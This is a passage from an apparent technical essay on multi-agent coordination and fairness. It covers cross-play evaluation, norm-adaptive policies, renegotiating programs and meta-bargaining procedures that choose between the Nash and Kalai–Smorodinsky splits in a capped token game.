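A convention may not appear in a small number of runs. If one run in ten adopts it, there is a 59% chance that it appears in none of five runs, but only a 4% chance that it appears in none of 30. The size of the cross-play matrix can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Thirty runs produce 870 off-diagonal cells, but each run's agents appear in 58 of them, so one odd run affects many cells. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole runs instead of individual cells.

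Averages can hide the conventions even when there are many runs. Suppose half the designers in the capped version follow the Nash solution and half follow Kalai–Smorodinsky. Across all pairings, player 1 averages 35 tokens and player 2 averages 50, although no pair of agents gets those payoffs. The average total of 85 could equally come from agents that never conflict but always leave 35 tokens unclaimed. Agents that leave tokens unclaimed need to ask for more, whereas resolving the conflict between conventions would require half the designers to accept a different idea of fairness.

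Grouping by payoffs helps, but agents in the same group may still fail to agree. In repeated Bach or Stravinsky, two agents that alternate between concerts can both earn (3, 1.5) with their own partners and yet alternate in opposite orders when paired with each other. If cross-play fails within a group, the likely cause is a difference in timing or labels, and the designer should check for these before blaming rival principles.

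The hardest error to notice occurs when training runs agree because they share a default in the code. Many programs start an agent with every action equally likely. Against a partner that picks its demand this way, an agent that demands x tokens in the uncapped version earns x(121 − x)/121 on average, which is highest at 60 or 61. In the capped version, player 1 still does best by demanding 60, and player 2 by demanding 60 or 61. Early training therefore pushes both players towards 60–60, the Nash solution. Thirty runs of such a program might all reach 60–60, and their agreement could be mistaken for evidence of a general principle.

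A small change to the program can remove this pull. In the capped version, player 2 never needs to demand less than 60. If the programmer deletes demands below 60 from player 2's options, player 1's best first response becomes 30 or 31. Designers should therefore start their runs from widely different demands and pair agents from different programs, as Wolski and colleagues did for a cooperative game.

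Researchers can't reset a language model's starting habits in this way, and similar models may share many of them. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, had 23 open-weight models play four cooperation games in 276 pairings, including each model with itself. One of the games was a five-round demand game over a dollar. Pairs whose internal representations of text were more alike cooperated better, even after the researchers allowed for differences in size and ability. If two models from one family agree on a split, a designer still has to test them with models from other families before relying on that agreement.

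## Settling a disagreement about fairness

Designers who disagree about how to split the tokens have to agree on more than a training method. They could share a rule that picks one split, build agents that can follow several principles, or adopt a procedure for combining rival proposals. Any of these can give one side tokens that the other wanted, so the designers may also disagree about which to adopt.

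### Choosing a split in advance

A shared tie-breaking function like the one Treutlein and colleagues propose works well when everyone gets the same reward. In the two-round lever game, every designer earns ½ whether the function picks "repeat" or "switch". But in the capped token problem, player 1 gets 20 more tokens if the function picks the Nash split than if it picks the Kalai–Smorodinsky split, so whoever writes the function decides who gets those tokens.

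Leaving the choice to a random function doesn't avoid the dispute. If each of the 61 efficient whole-number splits is equally likely to rank first, player 1 gets 30 tokens on average and player 2 gets 90. Player 1 would get more from either the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky split, so player 1's designer has good reason to reject the random function.

A written principle that names one solution has the same drawback. A coordination-friendly definition can tell language models to avoid arbitrary conventions without favouring either side, but "divide by the Nash solution" leaves player 2 with 20 fewer tokens than the Kalai–Smorodinsky split. A central authority, such as the operator of an online market, could impose a principle anyway. Both players would then do better than if they demanded 60 and 80 and got nothing, but the authority would be deciding who gets more.

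The conflict of interest disappears if each designer's agents take both seats equally often. The Nash split then gives a designer 60 tokens every time, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky split gives 40 in one seat and 80 in the other, which also averages 60. The designers may still disagree on principle, but neither loses tokens on average by accepting the other's split. A company whose agents only sell is always in the same seat, so the choice of split still affects how many tokens it gets.

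Stastny and colleagues expect that in complex systems, even designers who agree on a principle will find it intractable to coordinate fully on how to train for it. They therefore call for methods that need only a little communication.

### Agents that can follow more than one principle

Stastny and colleagues propose norm-adaptive policies, which can follow different norms depending on what has happened in the game so far. A norm here consists of policies that comply with it, a test for departures from it and a punishment for them. Their example extends approximate Markov tit-for-tat, the method that cooperates until it detects a defection. The designer gives the agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of just one, and the agent then plays as follows:

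1. It starts with one welfare function from the set, chosen at random or in order of preference.
2. If its partner seems to be following a different welfare function, it draws again from its own set.
3. If its partner seems to be defecting, it punishes.

Before punishing a partner, the agent checks whether the partner is following a different fairness norm. In a repeated version of the token game, if player 1 starts with the Nash solution, it could recognise a demand of 80 as the Kalai–Smorodinsky demand and draw again. A demand of 100 fits neither solution, so the agent would treat it as defection.

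The random draw matters when both agents are flexible. If a Nash agent and a Kalai–Smorodinsky agent each switched to the other solution after every mismatch, they would never match. If they instead drew at random from the same two solutions, they would match half the time. Matches are less likely with larger sets. If each agent accepts four welfare functions and they have only one in common, a pair of draws has a 1 in 16 chance of matching. Stastny and colleagues therefore suggest giving a higher probability to the functions that the partner is likely to use.

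In repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, these agents failed to coordinate only when their two sets of welfare functions did not overlap. The next table shows their normalised scores in the Coin Game variant alongside those of agents with a single principle.

| Coin Game variant, cross-play | Second player accepts only utilitarian | Second player accepts only inequity-averse | Second player accepts both |
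|---|---|---|---|
| **First player accepts only utilitarian** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **First player accepts only inequity-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **First player accepts both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The lowest score, 0.12, rises to 0.69 if the second player becomes flexible, or to 0.91 if the first player does. But with a utilitarian second player, a flexible first player scores slightly lower than an inequity-averse one. The scores also don't show which player gave way, because success by either principle counts.

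The method needs several rounds so that an agent has time to react to its partner's norm. It also assumes that each agent knows the other's rewards, and the designer has to write the list of welfare functions by hand. An agent may mistake its partner for a defector if the partner's welfare function is not on the list.

### What flexibility costs

Agents that can communicate before they play can tell each other which norms they accept, instead of learning this by trial and error. In their earlier draft, Stastny and colleagues describe a protocol for doing so. Each designer trains a separate policy for each welfare function it accepts, and the agents announce their sets of accepted functions. If the sets overlap, the protocol draws one function at random from the overlap, and both agents play their policies for it. Otherwise, each agent plays its default policy.

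The table gives the results for repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, where the utilitarian outcome favours player 1 and the inequity-averse outcome favours player 2. It omits the option of announcing only the principle that favours the other player, which never gives a player a higher payoff than announcing both.

| | Player 2 announces only inequity-averse | Player 2 announces both |
|---|---|---|
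| **Player 1 announces only utilitarian** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1 announces both** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

When both players are flexible, player 1 averages 3 and player 2 averages 1.5. But either player can do better by insisting on one outcome while the other stays flexible. Player 1 can get 4 by insisting on the utilitarian outcome, and player 2 can get 2 by insisting on the inequity-averse one. If both insist, both get nothing.

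The protocol still helps designers who care only about their own payoffs. In the equilibrium where both players randomise, each insists a third of the time, so they fail to agree in one game in nine on average. Their average payoffs are 2.67 and 1.33, double those in the corresponding equilibrium of a single round without announcements.

In pure coordination, a player loses nothing by being flexible. Suppose two players each get 1 if they choose the same one of two options, and they use the same protocol to choose it. A player who announces both options gets 1 whatever the other announces. Insisting on a single option can't raise that payoff and may reduce it to 0.

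A designer can limit an agent's losses from flexibility by having it accept only impartial welfare functions. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a game with two efficient equilibria, worth (15, 10) and (1, 11). No impartial welfare function selects the second, so a flexible agent need not accept it just because player 2 prefers it. Similarly, if player 1 accepts only the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions in the token game, it may end up with 40 tokens instead of 60, but it will not end up with 10.

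No policy can remove the loss entirely, as the token game shows. Suppose two Nash agents are in equilibrium with each other, and so are two Kalai–Smorodinsky agents. When a Nash player 1 meets a Kalai–Smorodinsky player 2, player 1 can get at most 40 tokens. If it could get more, player 1 in the Kalai–Smorodinsky pair would gain by switching to the Nash policy, and that pair would not be in equilibrium. By the same reasoning, player 2 can get at most 60. The pair therefore loses at least 20 tokens, even if the agents can talk to each other. To avoid the loss, the designers must give up one of the two equilibria, and then some player could gain by changing its policy. Stastny and colleagues state the same limit for the case where the two agents swap seats, but their argument doesn't establish it for that case.

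Agents that can read each other's code can at least lose less when they fail to agree. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that renegotiate when their default choices clash. In its example, two AI assistants schedule a meeting. The first slot is worth (3, 1), the second (1, 3) and the third (1, 1), and there is no meeting if they choose different slots. Each assistant can hold out for its favourite but agree to fall back on the third slot if their choices differ.

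More generally, each program specifies a set of outcomes it would accept instead of the clash, which can depend on the other program's set. If the sets overlap, a shared selection rule picks an outcome from the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player expects to do at least as well with a program that secures at least the player's lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. The proof assumes that players don't expect others to punish them for being willing to renegotiate.

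In the capped token problem, this guarantees 60 tokens to player 2 and nothing to player 1, because player 1 has no use for more than 60. If the only efficient agreements ran from 60–60 to 40–80, player 1 would be guaranteed 40 tokens and player 2 would be guaranteed 60, leaving 20 in dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that renegotiation can't guarantee more than this, because each player may still expect to win by holding out.

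### Bargaining over principles

Designers could also agree on a procedure that turns two proposed solutions into one agreement. In *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986), van Damme studied one in which each player proposes a bargaining solution and demands the payoff that solution would give it. The procedure then removes every agreement that gives a player more than it demanded. The players apply their solutions to the remaining agreements, and the process repeats.

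Suppose player 1 proposes the Nash solution in the capped token problem and player 2 proposes Kalai–Smorodinsky.

| Round | Most that player 2 could get | Player 1's demand | Player 2's demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 60 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 68.6 |
| 3 | 68.6 | 60 | 64 |
| 4 | 64 | 60 | 61.9 |

Player 2's demand keeps falling towards 60, because the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution depends on the most that player 2 could get. Player 1 never gives up a token, because the Nash solution is independent of irrelevant alternatives.

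Van Damme proved that only the Nash solution is an equilibrium proposal in every bargaining problem when players may propose only solutions that are efficient, symmetric, scale-invariant and risk-sensitive. A solution is risk-sensitive if a player does no worse when the opponent becomes more averse to risk. These conditions exclude the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions, which aren't scale-invariant. Trockel (2002) later arrived at the Nash solution with a procedure that allows every bargaining solution and any number of players.

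Supporters of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution have good reason to reject van Damme's procedure. The procedure removes agreements that favoured player 2 and lets player 1's demand stay the same. They already object to Nash's axiom for allowing this.

Other procedures lead to other solutions. *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003) reports that Chun modified van Damme's procedure in 1988 so that only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution passes the same test. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* modifies Chun's version so that only the egalitarian solution does. Two designers who know these results would probably disagree about which procedure to use, as they did about the split.

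Van Damme's procedure can also waste tokens, as Naeve-Steinweg (1999) pointed out in *A note on van Damme's mechanism*. If player 1 proposes Kalai–Smorodinsky and player 2 proposes Nash, they demand 40 and 60. The procedure removes every agreement that gives either of them more, so nobody gets the remaining 20 tokens. Naeve-Steinweg proposed a modified version that leads to the same conclusions.

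Ordinary rules of negotiation can also favour a solution. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) studied players who take turns making offers and want to settle because they are impatient or fear that talks will break down. The outcome approaches the Nash solution as these pressures become negligible. In *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems*, Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014) designed a procedure that leads to the Nash solution if players can't revise their claims and to Kalai–Smorodinsky if they can revise them without limit. In *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026), players take turns proposing sets of alternatives from which the other must choose, and they reach a compromise that depends on putting their preferences on a common scale. Designers who agree only that their agents should take turns making offers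 may therefore have chosen a split without realising it.

Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, find a middle ground by raising the disagreement point step by step until it reaches an efficient agreement. One way to do this in the token problem is to guarantee each player the lower of its payoffs under the two proposals, which is 40 for player 1 and 60 for player 2. That leaves 20 tokens, and either player could use all of them. The remaining problem is symmetric, so the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both divide these tokens 10–10, for a final split of 50–70. If the agents play a demand game for the 20 tokens, other-play with player swaps will also find the equal division.

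This compromise rewards extreme proposals. If player 2 could propose taking all 120 tokens, the guarantees would fall to 0 and 60. Dividing the remaining 60 equally would then raise player 2's share from 70 tokens to 90. The designers would need to agree beforehand on which solutions the players may propose.

Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza (2012), in *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*, propose a procedure in which the Nash solution is a compromise between players with dual egalitarian criteria. The Nash solution would be harder to present as a compromise to a designer who already opposes it.

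### Drawing lots

A simpler method is to toss a coin between the two solutions. In the capped token problem, an even chance of 60–60 or 40–80 gives the players 50 and 70 tokens on average. Once both agents have seen the result, neither gains by ignoring it. If the coin selects 40–80, for example, player 1 can't get more than 40 from a partner that demands 80.

The average is efficient here because both splits lie on the same straight line of efficient agreements. When efficient payoffs follow a curve, averaging two agreements can leave both players worse off than some single agreement would. Conley and Chakravorti (2004), in *Bargaining efficiency and the repeated prisoners' dilemma*, found that this loss doesn't occur in any infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma if the players randomise between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. The result may not hold for other games or other pairs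 of solutions.

A cruder lottery, in which a coin toss decides who gets their best possible payoff and who gets nothing, can waste a lot. In the token problem, the players would average 30 and 60. Rachmilevitch (2014), in *Randomized dictatorship and the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution*, notes that both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are better than this lottery in expectation.

Designers can also disagree about the odds each principle should get. Each additional ten percentage points of probability on the Nash solution moves an average of two tokens from player 2 to player 1. Even if every proposed principle gets the same chance, the result depends on which principles are proposed. If player 1's designer adds the egalitarian solution, which also recommends 60–60, the averages become 53.3 tokens for player 1 and 66.7 for player 2.

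### The work left for other-play

Suppose the designers settle on a 50–70 split. They can reward both agents with the smaller of u₁/50 and u₂/70, which is highest only at that split. Every designer now trains agents on the same game with the same reward, as other-play requires. The agents may still have to choose among several identical contract forms to sign, take turns or interpret messages.

The order of moves often doesn't affect the split. If the contract is valid whoever signs first, "player 1 signs first" and "player 2 signs first" give the same reward. The cap makes the players different, so these two conventions aren't relabelings of each other, and other-play leaves them tied. A shared tie-breaking function can then choose one without anyone losing tokens. If the first to sign could change the terms, the order would be part of the bargain, and the designers would have to settle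 it themselves.

Taking turns can involve a small conflict of interest. Suppose each round of repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky counts 96% as much as the one before, and the designers agree that their agents should alternate between the concerts. The table compares three ways to begin.

| How the agents begin | Player 1's average payoff | Player 2's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Bach first | 3.02 | 1.49 |
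| Stravinsky first | 2.98 | 1.51 |
| Choose at random until they meet, then alternate | 2.88 | 1.44 |

Choosing at random needs no agreement about which concert comes first, and an agent trained with other-play could learn to do this if the training reward treats the concerts alike. But the agents miss one concert on average before they meet. Both players do better by accepting either fixed order, so the designers should pick one.

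Agents can use messages to announce which principles they accept only if the messages already have a shared meaning. If the messages are arbitrary symbols, other-play teaches agents not to rely on them, just as it teaches Alice not to rely on the light in Cat and Dog. In a repeated game, an agent can instead show which principle it accepts by making a demand in an early round. A demand of 80 by player 2 has the same consequences whatever it is called, so a partner that knows the payoffs can recognise it as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, though the players may lose that round's tokens.

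Designers can avoid that round by agreeing on a message format. DiGiovanni and colleagues similarly compare choosing the selection rule in their renegotiation procedure to choosing a programming language. The players must all use the same rule, but none has a reason to prefer one over another, because each can adjust the set it announces to get the same outcome.
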